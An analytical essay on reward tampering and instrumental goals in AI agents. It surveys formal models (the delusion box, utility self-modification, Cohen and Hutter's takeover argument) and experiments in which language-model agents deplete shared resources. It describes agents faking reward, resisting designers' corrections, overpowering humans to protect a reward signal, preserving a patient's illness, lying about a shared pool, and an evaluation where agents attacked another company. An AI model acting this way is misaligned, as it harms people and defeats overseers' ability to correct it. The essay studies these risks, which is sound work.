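A brewer who wants beer values a state of the world, while one who wants a high number in the ledger values a signal that normally matches that state but can differ from it. Suppose the brewery makes 100 barrels a year, and forging the ledger to show 1,000 would take enough time to reduce output by one barrel. Both brewers know that the forgery would leave them with 99 barrels. The one who wants beer therefore leaves the ledger alone, and the one who wants a high number forges it.

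Reward tampering, also called wireheading, means raising the recorded reward by interfering with how it is produced or measured. It is a success in itself only for an agent that values the recorded reward. The brewer who wants beer might forge a ledger to get a bank loan for a bigger vat, but would keep an accurate copy to know how much they are really brewing. Accurate measurement is therefore a background condition for this brewer. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) lists "counterfeit utility prevention", roughly guarding against fake success, among the instrumental goals that researchers have identified.

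We might therefore try to build agents that value states of the world. Hibbard, in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, recommends calculating an agent's utility from its model of the world. In such a model, forging the ledger leaves the vats unchanged, so the agent gains nothing. But the agent needs an accurate model. Hibbard's example is someone who mistakes a pistol on the table for a hair dryer and shoots themselves while trying to dry their hair.

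### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) ask which kinds of agent would tamper with their inputs if they could. They imagine a "delusion box", any mechanism that lets an agent alter its inputs before they reach it. Each action has two parts, a program for the box and an act in the world beyond it. The box initially passes everything through unchanged. Ring and Orseau consider four ideal planners that learn about their environment and differ in their goals. The paper's arguments are mostly informal rather than full proofs.

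The reward-seeking agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step and wants the largest total over a fixed number of steps. If it knows about the box, it sets the box to show a reward of 1 forever. If it is unsure, let P be the probability that the box exists and r the average reward per step the agent would get without using it. Using the box gives an expected reward of at least P per step. Not using it gives at most P × r + (1 − P), which assumes the agent would earn the full reward in a world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box once P is greater than 1/(2 − r), if not sooner. That threshold is about 67 percent if the agent would average 0.5 per step without using the box, and about 91 percent if it would average 0.9.

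The goal-seeking agent gets credit once, when it reaches its goal, and each step of delay halves the credit. Ring and Orseau define the goal by what the agent observes rather than by the state of the world, so a brewer whose goal is to see a full cellar can reach it with a good enough picture of one. Suppose the agent needs ten steps to reach its goal without the box and four to fake the right observations with it. It will then use the box if it thinks there is more than a 1 in 64 chance that the box exists.

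The prediction-seeking agent scores a point whenever it correctly predicts its next input. Unlike the outside world, a box that repeats one pattern will never surprise it, so this agent uses the box too.

The knowledge-seeking agent wants to rule out as many possible worlds as it can. The box shows only what the agent has set it to show, so once the agent knows the box exists, it learns nothing more from using it. Ring and Orseau argue that the optimal version of this agent would not use the box consistently, and they expect similar behavior from a version that is still learning. This agent is the only one of the four that needs to keep observing the outside world to get what it wants. They conclude that it may be the most suitable design for a general AI. But curiosity is a poor reason to expect an agent to keep a spring clean, because it can learn a lot about the spring by poisoning it.

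Ring and Orseau compare the reward-seeking agent's use of the box to drug use, but the agent can still reason and still receives information about the world, because it can change the reward and leave the rest of its input alone. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace what they would otherwise see, so they lose that information.

### An agent that can rewrite its own goal

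An agent might also leave the signal alone and change the standard it judges by. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes a chess-playing AI that makes its moves through a text interface. A bug in the interface lets it submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. It would then count every game as a perfect success, however badly it played.

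Whether the agent submits the command depends on which goal it uses to judge the future and whether it foresees that its play will change. Suppose it now wins 60 percent of its games and would win none if it stopped caring about winning. Everitt and colleagues distinguish three kinds of agent, which would expect the following scores per game.

| Agent | How it judges the future | Keep the goal | Replace the goal |
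|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By whatever goal it will have at the time | 0.6 | 1 |
| Ignorant | By its present goal, assuming it will play as it does now | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Realistic | By its present goal, expecting to play worse | 0.6 | 0 |

Everitt and colleagues prove general versions of these results. For the hedonistic agent, replacing its goal is optimal. The ignorant agent is indifferent to modifying itself, so it may damage itself by accident. The realistic agent may rewrite itself, for example to run faster, but every version it turns itself into will still act optimally by the original goal. This holds for every optimal policy, whereas Hibbard had proved only that at least one optimal policy leaves the goal alone. Omohundro's argument that agents will preserve their goals therefore works for realistic agents but not for the other two.

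Even a realistic agent may tamper with its reward. As Everitt and colleagues note, their theorem doesn't rule out the chess agent altering the chessboard program so that it reports wins the agent never had. If the agent's present goal is to receive reward, it can keep that goal and fake the reward. Similarly, a brewer who wants a high number in the ledger would refuse a drug that made them stop caring about the number, because they would then stop forging it.

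Such an agent is also hard to correct. If its designers meant "beer" but wrote "number in the ledger", a realistic agent will resist their attempts to fix the mistake, because the corrected version would do worse by its current goal.

### Is it irrational to drop a goal?

Bostrom lists goal preservation as a convergent instrumental goal, but Southan, Ward and Semler deny in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality requires it. They distinguish means-rationality, taking suitable means to your ends, from ends-rationality, choosing your ends for good reasons. The instrumental convergence thesis relies only on means-rationality because it is supposed to apply to agents regardless of their ends.

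Suppose a brewer plans to brew tomorrow but will lose all interest overnight unless they take a pill this evening. They don't take it, and the next day they brew nothing. This evening they still have the goal and haven't yet failed to achieve it, and by the time they fail to brew, they no longer have it. The timing problem is that, on Southan and colleagues' view, there is no time at which the brewer fails to take a required means to a goal they have.

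One reply is that the brewer acts irrationally this evening, because they still want the beer and know they need the pill to make it, but don't take it. Southan and colleagues answer that means-rationality doesn't forbid you to set yourself up to fail at a goal you will no longer have by then. But if a brewer burned down the brewhouse this evening while still wanting to brew tomorrow, we would call that irrational without waiting to see whether any beer got made. It is hard to see why the brewer's motivation should be treated differently from the brewhouse, since the beer depends equally on both.

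The timing problem has more support in the philosophical debate about what instrumental rationality requires. Suppose someone has an end and believes a means is necessary for it, but doesn't intend to take that means. On the "wide-scope" view, rationality requires only that they stop combining these attitudes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* says they can do this by intending the means, dropping the end, or dropping the belief that the means is necessary. It also gives the objection that these options don't seem equally rational. A brewer who can't be bothered to look after the spring could give up brewing, but it would be odd to stop believing that beer needs water.

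Southan and colleagues accept that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and they do not predict that AI systems will drop their goals. Their claim is therefore compatible with a tendency to keep goals. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, an early draft of his work on the subject, Gallow finds such a tendency even among agents whose desires are chosen at random.

The dispute matters little for an agent we define as choosing whatever plan leads to the most beer over the years. That agent is realistic in Everitt and colleagues' sense, so it will keep its goal. But not everything we might call a goal works like this. Someone could want to brew whenever they feel like it, and not mind if they never feel like it again. They might look after the spring for years and then lose interest overnight, without forging anything or making a mistake.

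### What a tampering agent still protects

The brewer with the forged ledger no longer needs the spring, but still needs the ledger and has to stop anyone from correcting it. Likewise, an AI that tampers with its reward needs the hardware that stores and reads the reward, electricity to run that hardware, and continued control of the signal. The preservation argument still applies to this agent, but the agent has reason to preserve different background conditions.

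Ring and Orseau reach a similar result when they let the environment rewrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, the code can only be the original program or a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to show a reward of 0. The original program can use the box to get the full reward of 1 at every step, for exactly as long as nothing replaces it. Its best plan is therefore the same as that of an agent whose only goal is to survive.

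The other agents can also die in this version, and their choices are harder. The goal-seeking agent might first secure a safe place to use the box by hiding, removing threats or negotiating. The prediction-seeking agent has to watch for danger to live longer, but it makes wrong predictions whenever it looks at the real world. The knowledge-seeking agent also tries to survive, but only because it must be alive to learn.

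Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022) that an agent of this kind could be extremely dangerous. Cohen explains the argument in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an episode of the podcast Hear This Idea. In his example, a magic box has a screen that shows how good the world is, as a number from 0 to 1. A camera reads the number and sends it to an AI, which learns how its actions affect the number and tries to raise it. The box is never wrong, so the designers don't have the usual problem of a badly chosen proxy.

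The AI can't tell from its training whether its reward is the number on the screen or the number the camera sends, because the two always matched. A capable AI can find out with an experiment, such as holding a card that reads "1" in front of the camera. If its reward goes up, it has learned that the reward comes from the camera's number, and that it can get a perfect score without improving the world.

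It would help if the designers could tell the AI to improve the world, but Cohen says in the episode that there is no clear way to turn such a sentence into a program that chooses actions accordingly. Language models now follow written instructions fairly well, but developers train them to do so partly with rewards, so a similar ambiguity can arise.

With the card in place, the AI can't get more than 1 per step, but it can try to keep getting that reward for longer. If it gets a reward of 1 a year and there is a 1 percent chance each year that someone permanently takes the card away, it can expect about 100 years of reward. If it cuts the risk to 0.1 percent, it can expect about 1,000. It can always use more energy and more guards to reduce the risk a little further, and people need some of the same resources to live. In an article on The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter conclude that if someone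 deployed a sufficiently advanced agent trained by reinforcement learning, humanity would probably not survive.

How far the AI would go depends partly on how much it discounts later rewards. Suppose it can cut the yearly risk from 1 percent to 0.1 percent only by overpowering everyone who might interfere, and that it loses everything if it tries and fails. If it doesn't discount, success gives it an expected 1,000 years of reward and staying quiet gives it 100, so it attacks if its chance of success is above 10 percent. With a discount rate of 10 percent a year, those values fall to about 10.9 and 10 years of reward, so it attacks only if its chance of success is above about 92 percent.

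The most basic objection is that trained systems may not have reward as their goal. Reward changes how a system behaves during training, but the system may end up with a different goal, such as winning at chess, or with nothing we would call a goal. People sometimes compare this to evolution, which favoured humans who left many descendants, although few humans try to have as many as possible. This is a good reason not to assume that every system trained by reward will try to seize the source of the reward. It doesn't refute the argument for the agent Cohen describes, which predicts its future reward and picks whatever actions increase it.

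There is some evidence that current systems can take a strong interest in the measure. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report by researchers from METR and Redwood Research, examined OpenAI agents that attacked another company during an evaluation. It found that the agents seemed to care more about learning how they were scored than about stealing the answers. An agent could have this interest because it wants a high score for its own sake, or because it believes the job requires a high score.

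Developers could also avoid building the kind of agent the argument describes. The podcast discusses "myopic" agents, which care only about rewards in the near future. Such an agent may still hold up the card, but it has no reason to spend years defending it. A risk-averse agent might never try the card, because it doesn't know what would happen. An AI trained to imitate people doesn't choose its actions to maximise reward. These designs may be safer, but they give up some of what makes reinforcement learning attractive. Cohen recommends reinforcement learning for tasks where we want an AI to pursue a long-term goal and not merely copy a human pursuing one.

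Some tampering agents may also be harmless. Everitt and colleagues mention that an agent that has rewritten its own goal might not care whether anyone shuts it down, though they don't work out when this would happen. For example, an agent whose new goal counts every possible future as perfect, including those in which it is switched off, has no reason to protect anything. An agent that needs to keep receiving a signal is more dangerous, because switching it off would end the signal.

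### The rats that starved

Rats can tamper with their reward if an experimenter gives them the equipment. Electrical stimulation of certain parts of a rat's brain is strongly rewarding, and a rat will press a lever to get it. In one early experiment, a rat pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours. Other rats crossed an electrified grid to reach the lever.

In *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation*, Routtenberg and Lindy (1965) gave hungry rats a choice between food and brain stimulation. The rats could eat only in the chamber where the stimulation was available. Some worked for the stimulation instead of eating and starved to death.

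A rat's reward system normally steers it towards food, among other things. The electrode provides the reward without the food, as the pen provides the brewer's number without the beer. But the rat has to eat to stay alive and keep pressing the lever. If it pressed day and night except for an hour a day to eat, it would lose only about 4 percent of its daily presses and could go on pressing for months. Starving is therefore clearly self-defeating if we count stimulation over the rat's whole life.

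Ring and Orseau's reward-seeking agent would have stopped to eat, because it understands what could destroy it and plans many steps ahead. A rat probably doesn't know that skipping meals will end the stimulation, and the next press may matter far more to it than anything later. If it cares only about the next few minutes, its behavior is impatient but doesn't defeat its own aims. Either way, its need for a living body did not lead it to keep that body alive. An equally short-sighted artificial agent might neglect its own power supply.

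## Experiments in which agents exhaust what they live on

We can't ask a rat whether it knew that skipping meals would end the stimulation. Artificial agents are easier to study because researchers write the rules of the agent's world and can watch what it does at each stage of training. An agent may use up a renewable resource because it doesn't know that the resource grows back only from what it leaves, in which case the second premise of the preservation argument is false. Or it may know this but expect others to take whatever it leaves, in which case the sixth premise is false. The resource runs out either way, so the experiments need other ways to tell the two cases apart.

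### The agent that cut down every tree

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) built a simulated world called Tree Gridworld, where an agent moves around a 10 × 10 grid that starts with ten trees. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each tree it chops, and the tree disappears. New trees appear at random places, more often when more trees are standing. With n trees standing, the chance of a new one at each step is 0.3 × log(1 + n)/log(11), but never less than one in a million.

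| Trees standing | Chance of a new tree per step | Average wait for it |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.29 | 3.5 steps |
| 5 | 0.22 | 4.5 steps |
| 1 | 0.087 | 12 steps |
| 0 | 0.000001 | 1,000,000 steps |

The last tree is worth far more standing than chopped. Chopping it earns a reward of 1, but the next tree then takes a million steps to appear instead of about twelve.

The agent learned while acting in 256 copies of the world at once, none of which was ever reset. At first it moved at random and rarely chopped anything, so there were usually ten trees. As it got better at chopping, its reward rose and the number of trees fell. It kept chopping even when only one to three trees were left, and most of the copies lost all their trees. The agent then got almost no reward for a long time. Eventually it learned to leave the last few trees alone, and both the trees and the reward recovered. By the end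 it chopped readily when there were seven or more trees and mostly ignored them when there were fewer, so there were usually between six and nine.

Early in training, the agent was so bad at chopping that its dependence on the trees didn't show. There were nearly always plenty of trees, so chopping faster always earned more. Everything it experienced fitted "chop as fast as you can" just as well as "chop only as fast as the trees grow back". These rules lead to different actions only when trees are scarce, and trees became scarce only once the agent was skilled enough to deplete them. Shah and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which a system gets correct feedback in training but then competently pursues the wrong goal in a new situation.

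The agent most likely cleared the trees out of ignorance, not impatience. An impatient agent might also clear them, as an owner with a high enough discount rate would empty a fishery. But this agent later kept its trees under the same reward and training method, so it evidently did better by its own standard when it spared them.

An agent can learn from experience what its proxy depends on only if it can recover from its first serious mistake. This agent could recover because, even if all 256 copies were bare, a tree would appear in one of them about every 3,900 steps, and the agent could learn from it. When Shah and colleagues set the minimum chance of a new tree to zero, the trees never came back and the agent never recovered.

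### Language models that began well and drifted

Researchers can tell a language model such a rule, so it doesn't have to learn it by trial and error. In *BioBlue* (2025, revised February 2026), Pihlakas and Kuriakose gave two small language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, four simple management tasks. Each model did every task ten times, with 100 steps per run. At each step, the model received the full history of the run and output one or two numbers.

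In one task, the model harvests potatoes from a stock that holds at most 20. After each harvest, the simulation adds 1 to the number of potatoes left and raises the result to the power 1.1 to get the next stock, up to that limit. The model is told that leaving more potatoes means more will regrow. From a full stock, it can take 5 at every step forever, because that leaves 15, and 16 to the power 1.1 is about 21, which is enough to refill the stock.

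Neither model settled on this. GPT-4o mini let the stock build up and then took too little. At the end of one run, it was repeating the sequence 2, 3, 4 while the stock was at its limit. In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a post about the same experiments, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta report that Claude 3.5 Haiku took too much, which slowed regrowth, but didn't use up the stock entirely.

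The worst failures came when a model had two quantities to manage. In one task, it had to keep two levels close to 100 while random shocks pushed them up and down. It earned 1 for each unit it consumed, but once a level was more than 10 units from its target, it lost 10 for every unit of the difference. Both models mostly succeeded with a single level. With two, GPT-4o mini did well for 41 steps of one run, then kept adding to the second level until it was more than 220 units too high. In another run, it increased the amount it added by 5 at almost every step, until it was adding 325 at a time. The level ended almost 11,000 units too high, which brought a penalty of about 110,000 per step against a few hundred in reward.

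Another task lets the model collect ten units per step, divided as it likes between two goods. Each extra unit of a good earns less the more of it the model already has, and the model is penalized for imbalance. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku had almost equal amounts of the two after seven steps, but from the eleventh step on it put all ten units into the first good. By the end, ten more units of that good earned about 0.9, while ten of the neglected good would have earned about 6.3, so the model's choice was worse by every measure it had been given.

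Pihlakas and Kuriakose report no failure rates. They chose runs to illustrate types of failure, partly because averaging would hide differences in when failures begin and which quantity the model favours. Some runs went well from start to finish. We therefore know that these models can drift in this way, but not how often they do.

The paper compares the failures to a runaway optimiser, an agent that maximises one quantity without limit, and suggests four possible explanations. The models may copy their own recent actions. They may fall back on maximising without limit when unsure. Their training may have summed several rewards in a way that favours putting everything into one. Or a long, monotonous task may shift their internal state, somewhat as boredom or stress affects people.

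Copying is the simplest explanation, and it fits the 90 identical answers in a row from Claude 3.5 Haiku. It also fits the potato run, in which GPT-4o mini harvested too little, which a maximiser would not do. The acceleration could also be a continued pattern, since the obvious number after 15, 20 and 25 is 30.

But copying doesn't explain everything. The models had just as much history to copy in the single-level task, where they mostly did well. In the run that went wrong after 41 steps, the amounts rose and fell instead of repeating. The post says models usually don't recover once they flip, but this is partly due to the task. The model can't remove anything from a level that is too high, and the random shocks lower it by only about 1 per step on average, so an excess of 200 would take about 200 steps to disappear. The slow decline doesn't explain why the model kept adding more.

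Showing the models only the current state, which is all they need for these tasks, would help separate these explanations. If the drift disappeared, copying would be the likely cause. If the models still put everything into one quantity, the comparison with a runaway optimiser would be much more convincing.

### Five agents and one lake

In the experiments above, nobody else could take what the agent left. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of a language model share one resource. In the fishing version, the resource is a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately choose how much to catch, then see each other's catches and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. If the stock ever falls below 5 tons, it collapses and the fishing ends. Otherwise the game lasts twelve months.

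| Each agent catches | Total catch | Fish left | Fish next month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 12 | 60 | 40 | 80 |
| 15 | 75 | 25 | 50 |
| 20 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

If each of the five catches 10 tons every month, each ends the year with 120. If each tries to catch 12, the lake holds 80 tons in the second month and 40 in the third, when they empty it. Each has then caught only 32 tons.

GPT-4o did best among the models of the time. Its groups kept the resource going for all twelve months in 53.3 percent of runs, counting two other versions of the experiment, one with a pasture and one with a river. Claude 3 Opus groups did so in 46.7 percent of runs and GPT-4-turbo groups in 40 percent, while most of the other models never succeeded. Groups of Llama-3-8B agents used up everything in the first month.

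### Ignorance or a commons problem?

In the commons problem that Parfit's fishermen face, each gains by catching more, but all end up with less. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of a team of AI agents sharing a fixed daily allowance of credits for online services. An agent that sees others taking too many credits may rationally take more itself, which uses up the allowance even faster.

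In GovSim, whether overfishing is rational depends on what the other agents will do. Consider an agent that wants only the largest total catch for itself. If the lake is below its limit, a ton of fish left in it becomes two tons next month. Suppose the other four agents each take a tenth of the stock every month, which is their share of the sustainable catch. The agent could then catch the other six tenths of those two tons, or 1.2 tons, so it should leave the ton and wait until the last month to take everything it can. But if all five agents are going to empty the lake next month and get equal shares, it would get only 0.4 tons for the ton it left, so it should take the ton now.

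More generally, an agent catches more in total by holding back as long as the others will take less than half of next month's fish. A selfish agent that understands how the lake works therefore has reason to overfish before the last month only if it expects the others to take more than half. A sole owner has no competitors, so it would have reason to empty the lake early only if its discount rate were more than 100 percent a month.

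The 2024 results suggest that many of the models didn't understand how their harvests affected the lake. When Piatti and colleagues asked models to choose a harvest without any group discussion, even the best chose a sustainable amount only about 30 percent of the time. Models that did better on this test also made the resource last longer. In another experiment, telling every agent how much the group could take without shrinking the stock made the resource last four months longer on average. Agents that already knew this limit and were exceeding it for their own gain would have learned nothing new. But the information may also have helped by giving all five agents the same number to agree on.

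*Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) attributes overuse by groups of language-model agents to a mismatch of time horizons. This explanation also departs from the classical account of the commons, in which the users are rational.

Ignorance of the lake can't be the whole explanation. Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, kept GovSim's rules the same and added only descriptions of how the agents regarded, trusted or influenced one another. With three agents, groups with friendly relations did clearly better than groups with hostile ones in ten of twelve comparisons. The descriptions contained no information about how fish breed, but they may have changed how much each agent expected the others to catch. Groups with friendly relations didn't always do better than groups told nothing about relations, so part of the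 difference may come from hostile relations doing harm.

Piatti and colleagues also tested something close to a pure proxy-maximiser. After three months, they added a newcomer to a group of four GPT-4o agents and told it to maximise its own profit without caring about the others. The survival rate fell from 53.3 to 33.3 percent. In one successful run, the newcomer caught a lot at first but cut back after talking to the others. A well-informed profit-maximiser among restrained neighbours would have done the same, at least until the last month.

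### Agents that can't talk to each other

Communication makes it easier to know what others will do. Piatti and colleagues found that agents overused the resource by 22 percent more without it. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) removed communication and compared ways of instructing the agents to reason. All five agents were copies of one Qwen3.5 model, and they tested each method in 150 games. The table shows, for some of the methods, the average share of the twelve months for which the resource lasted.

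| How each agent reasons | Share of the game survived | Total catch |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the most useful action it can see | 26.5% | 155 |
| Infers the others' intentions | 16.4% | 117 |
| Predicts the others' next actions | 32.2% | 207 |
| Tests hypotheses about the others' strategies | 46.5% | 262 |
| Works out a division of the resource from the situation and its own role | 85.2% | 400 |

Yuan and colleagues think that predicting the others backfires, because an agent that expects the others to harvest has a reason to harvest first. This is the commons problem, and it agrees with the calculation for the selfish agent. But two of the three methods that model the other agents did better than the method that ignores them, so predicting the others can't be the main reason these groups failed.

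In the most successful method, Theory of Scene, each agent is told to decide whether the group has to share something out, and then to take only the part that belongs to its role. The method adds no new incentive to hold back, so an agent that was overfishing to get more than its share could still do so. Groups using it lasted about ten months on average, instead of three or four, which suggests that the agents mostly lacked a common rule and were willing to follow one.

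Some failures were also plain errors about the resource. When Yuan and colleagues removed the step in which agents consider their roles, survival fell to 58.1 percent. The agents divided up the whole capacity instead of the part that can grow back, which in a full lake means 20 tons each instead of 10.

### A king who chooses last

If agents exhausted a shared resource mainly because they feared what others would take, an agent that could control the resource should preserve it. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) gave one of four agents such control. The four share a pool of $120. After each round, the pool collapses if less than $12 is left. Otherwise the remaining money doubles, up to $120. Each agent earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what the group leaves in the pool.

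When the agents have equal power, all four choose at once and can take up to $30 each. A "boss" has the same limit but chooses last, after seeing what the others took. A "king" also chooses last and can take everything that remains.

With equal power, five of the six models in Borah's main comparison kept the pool going for all twelve rounds in every run, including GPT-4o, which had lost almost half its GovSim games. The payoffs may have helped, since these agents immediately earn something from whatever they leave in the pool. With a king, GPT-4o still succeeded every time and OpenAI's o3 succeeded in two runs out of five, while GPT-5 and the other three models always failed. Averaged over eleven models, a boss lowered the survival rate by 34.5 percent compared with equal power, and a king lowered it by 72.7 percent. When the king could also lie to the others about the size of the pool,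 the rate fell by 87.3 percent.

A king that empties the pool usually harms itself. Suppose the other three agents take $15 each, which leaves $75. If the king takes all of it, it earns 25 and there are no more rounds. If the king takes only $15, it earns 5 from that and another 15 from the $60 it leaves, and the pool refills. Over twelve such rounds, it would earn 240.

Borah's results show the same loss. The GPT-4o mini king took 96 percent of what the others left, and the pool collapsed almost immediately. The four agents together earned 42 on average, whereas each had earned about 258 with equal power. With GPT-5, the four together earned 185 under a king, less than the 231 that a single agent earned with equal power. Even if the king had received all 185, it would have earned more with equal power. The GPT-5 king usually took well under half of what remained, so the other agents probably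 contributed to the collapse.

The commons problem is a poor explanation for the GPT-4o mini king's behavior, because the king chose last and nobody could touch what it left until the pool had doubled. Simple ignorance is a poor explanation too. When Borah tested the models separately on questions about the game, GPT-4o mini chose a sustainable amount in all 50 questions that asked for one. All six models chose correctly at least 92 percent of the time when the choice was between taking the most now and earning more over several rounds.

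Borah concludes that the powerful agent's behavior, not faulty reasoning, causes the collapses. That reasonably explains who emptied the pool, but selfishness doesn't explain why a king would give up most of its own earnings. It seems more likely that the models could answer the question correctly when asked but failed to use the answer when they had to act. An agent can therefore correctly state what its proxy depends on and still not carry out the best plan it could have found.

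Some kings did behave as the preservation argument predicts. Borah shows runs from GPT-4o and o3 in which the pool survived. In those runs, the king took very little in the early rounds and a large share in the last. The brewery in the earlier example likewise looks after its spring until the brewery is about to close.

### When there isn't enough for everyone

In GovSim, agents can all survive if they show enough restraint. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) also studies what happens when restraint can't save them all. Each of five agents needs 7 units of fish per round. An agent that falls short uses its savings, and if these run out, it starves and leaves the game for good. The agents can write laws as short computer programs, for example to limit catches or expel a member. If a majority votes for a law, the simulation enforces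 it automatically.

Rehm tested eight models in three conditions, with 40 runs of each. In the first condition, the lake's capacity stays at 100 units, so the group can sustainably catch 50 and needs only 35. Here the power to make laws raised the share of runs that lasted all twelve rounds without starvation from 52.5 to 75 percent. We would expect this if binding rules helped with a commons problem, but the difference is no longer statistically significant after correcting for six such comparisons.

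In the second condition, the capacity gradually falls to 65, which just about supports five agents over the whole game if they save some of the early surplus. Five percent of runs succeeded, with or without laws. In the third condition, the capacity falls to 56, so the sustainable catch falls to 28, enough for four agents. One in 40 runs succeeded with laws, and none did without them.

Across the three conditions, about 17 percent of the agents' proposals included the obvious remedy of expelling members named on the ballot, but only 1.6 percent of those proposals passed. In the harshest condition, agents voted for their own removal 6 percent of the time. Agents that would have stayed voted for these proposals only 18 percent of the time, so self-interest may not fully explain why they failed. Many of the proposals were also badly designed, since 91 of 118 would have expelled two or more members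 when the lake could feed four.

On average, each of the five agents had about a 9 percent chance of lasting to the end of the game. If the group had expelled one member at random early on and then fished sustainably, each agent's chance would have been as high as 80 percent. Even an agent that cared only about its own survival should have voted for this lottery, provided it understood the alternative.

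Rehm found that agents were much more willing to accept something like this. In a separate experiment with one fixed law, they approved it 8.3 percent of the time when the ballot showed who would have to leave immediately, and 54.7 percent when the removal would come later and the ballot named nobody. But we should be careful about inferring these agents' aims from their votes. Under the worst scarcity, they accepted their own removal 91 percent of the time after reading a sentence about duty to the community, and 2.5 percent after reading one about self-interest. If one sentence can change an agent's aims this much, we need to know what it has just read to judge whether its overfishing is rational.

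In the harshest condition, two changes each raised success from 2.5 to 27.5 percent. The first was letting the models reason at greater length, which suggests that part of the problem was a failure to think ahead. All eleven groups that succeeded this way had removed at least one member. The second was giving the group a treasury of 100 units, and almost all of the groups that succeeded with it kept all five members. A group that fishes sustainably falls short by at most 7 units per round, so the treasury could cover the shortfall for the whole game. Even so, 29 of the 40 groups failed, and they overfished about as much as groups without a treasury.

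## Treating a means as an end

The agents that emptied their lakes and pools lost a means, and with it the end it served. An agent may also make the opposite mistake: it comes to value a means for its own sake, preserves it carefully and never pursues the end, as Parfit's miser does with money. Marklund and colleagues, who imagined the assistant that misread Alice's choice of vegetables, built a small formal model of how much damage this can do.

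### The angler who never lands a fish

The model has three states and two actions, "move" and "stay". We can picture it as an angler fishing. In the "common state", the angler waits for a bite and gets no reward. Each minute there is a small chance, ε, of reaching the "instrumental goal", a fish on the line, where the effort gives a reward of −1 a minute. From there the angler can reach the "terminal goal" by landing the fish, which gives a reward of M. The angler can choose to stay in either of the first two states, but always returns from the third to the common state after a minute. The angler aims to maximize the average reward per minute over an unlimited time, so later minutes count as much as earlier ones.

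Suppose M is 100 and ε is 1 percent. A bite takes 100 minutes on average, and the fish then spends one minute on the line and one in the net. A cycle therefore averages 102 minutes and earns 100 − 1 = 99, or about 0.97 a minute, which is the best possible average. The worst possible average is −1 a minute, which the angler gets by waiting for a bite and then holding the fish on the line forever.

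Suppose a proxy matches the true reward except that it gives 5 for each minute with a fish on the line. By this proxy, an agent that lands every fish averages (5 + 100)/102, or about 1.03 a minute, while an agent that holds its first fish on the line forever gets 5 a minute. An agent that follows the proxy therefore holds the fish, and its true reward is −1 a minute.

The proxy still rewards landing a fish 20 times as much as holding one on the line for a minute. But the agent can spend at most one minute in 102 with a newly landed fish, and it can spend nearly all its time with a fish on the line. Even a reward of 1 a minute for holding a fish would be enough to make the agent keep it on the line instead of landing it.

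This agent gets almost five times as much of its proxy as it would by landing fish, so its behavior isn't self-defeating by its own standard. Only the people who wanted fish are worse off. The agent is neither impatient nor mistaken about how fishing works.

The preservation argument also applies to this agent, which will take care of its rod and line. But it may protect the thing people wanted to get rid of. Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder, which can make people wash their hands or check their locks over and over. Human therapists ask a patient to resist the urge for perhaps a minute at first, then for longer. If the AI is rewarded for short periods of resistance, it does best by repeating them and never moving on to longer ones, because the reward stops once the patient is cured. The proxy's background conditions include the patient's illness,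 which the AI therefore has a reason to preserve.

Marklund and colleagues think something similar could happen with shutdown. Suppose people want the agent to shut down, and it gets a small reward for each step towards shutting down. The agent then has a reason to stay on and keep taking such steps.

An agent that treats a means as an end can also stop taking care of the other things its original goal required. A baker getting cocoa to bake with is careful with the eggs, but would have no use for them if cocoa were the goal.

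### How slight the confusion can be

Marklund and colleagues define the mistake as a mixture of reward and value. The value of a state reflects all the reward that an agent that acts well can expect from then on. For the angler, a fish on the line is worth about 97 more than an empty line. Landing the fish earns a net 99 but takes two minutes, during which the angler would otherwise have earned an average of 0.97 per minute. By the same reasoning, a newly landed fish is worth about 99 more than an empty line.

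Let r be the true reward, V the value and r̂ the proxy. The proxy conflates reward and value if

c × r̂ + k = (1 − β) × r + β × V

for some positive number c, some number k, and some β that is above 0 and no more than 1. Since c and k don't affect the agent's choices, only β matters. The closer β is to 1, the more the proxy pays for good prospects instead of good results.

The table shows how this affects the angler when M is 100, ε is 1 percent, and the proxy reward for waiting is 0.

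| β | Proxy reward, fish on the line | Proxy reward, landed fish | Proxy average if it lands fish | Proxy average if it holds one | True average of the plan it chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (true reward) | −1 | 100 | 0.97 | −1 | 0.97 |
| 1% | −0.02 | 99.99 | 0.98 | −0.02 | 0.97 |
| 3% | 1.94 | 99.97 | 1.00 | 1.94 | −1 |
| 100% | 97.06 | 99.03 | 1.92 | 97.06 | −1 |

When β reaches about 2 percent, the agent following the proxy switches from the best possible policy to the worst.

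Marklund and colleagues prove that any degree of conflation leads to the worst possible average if M is large enough and ε is small enough. Their proof assumes that ε is below β/3 and M is above 9/β², so if β is 1 percent, the fish must be worth more than 90,000. Less extreme numbers can have the same effect, such as a fish worth 200 and a bite every 250 minutes.

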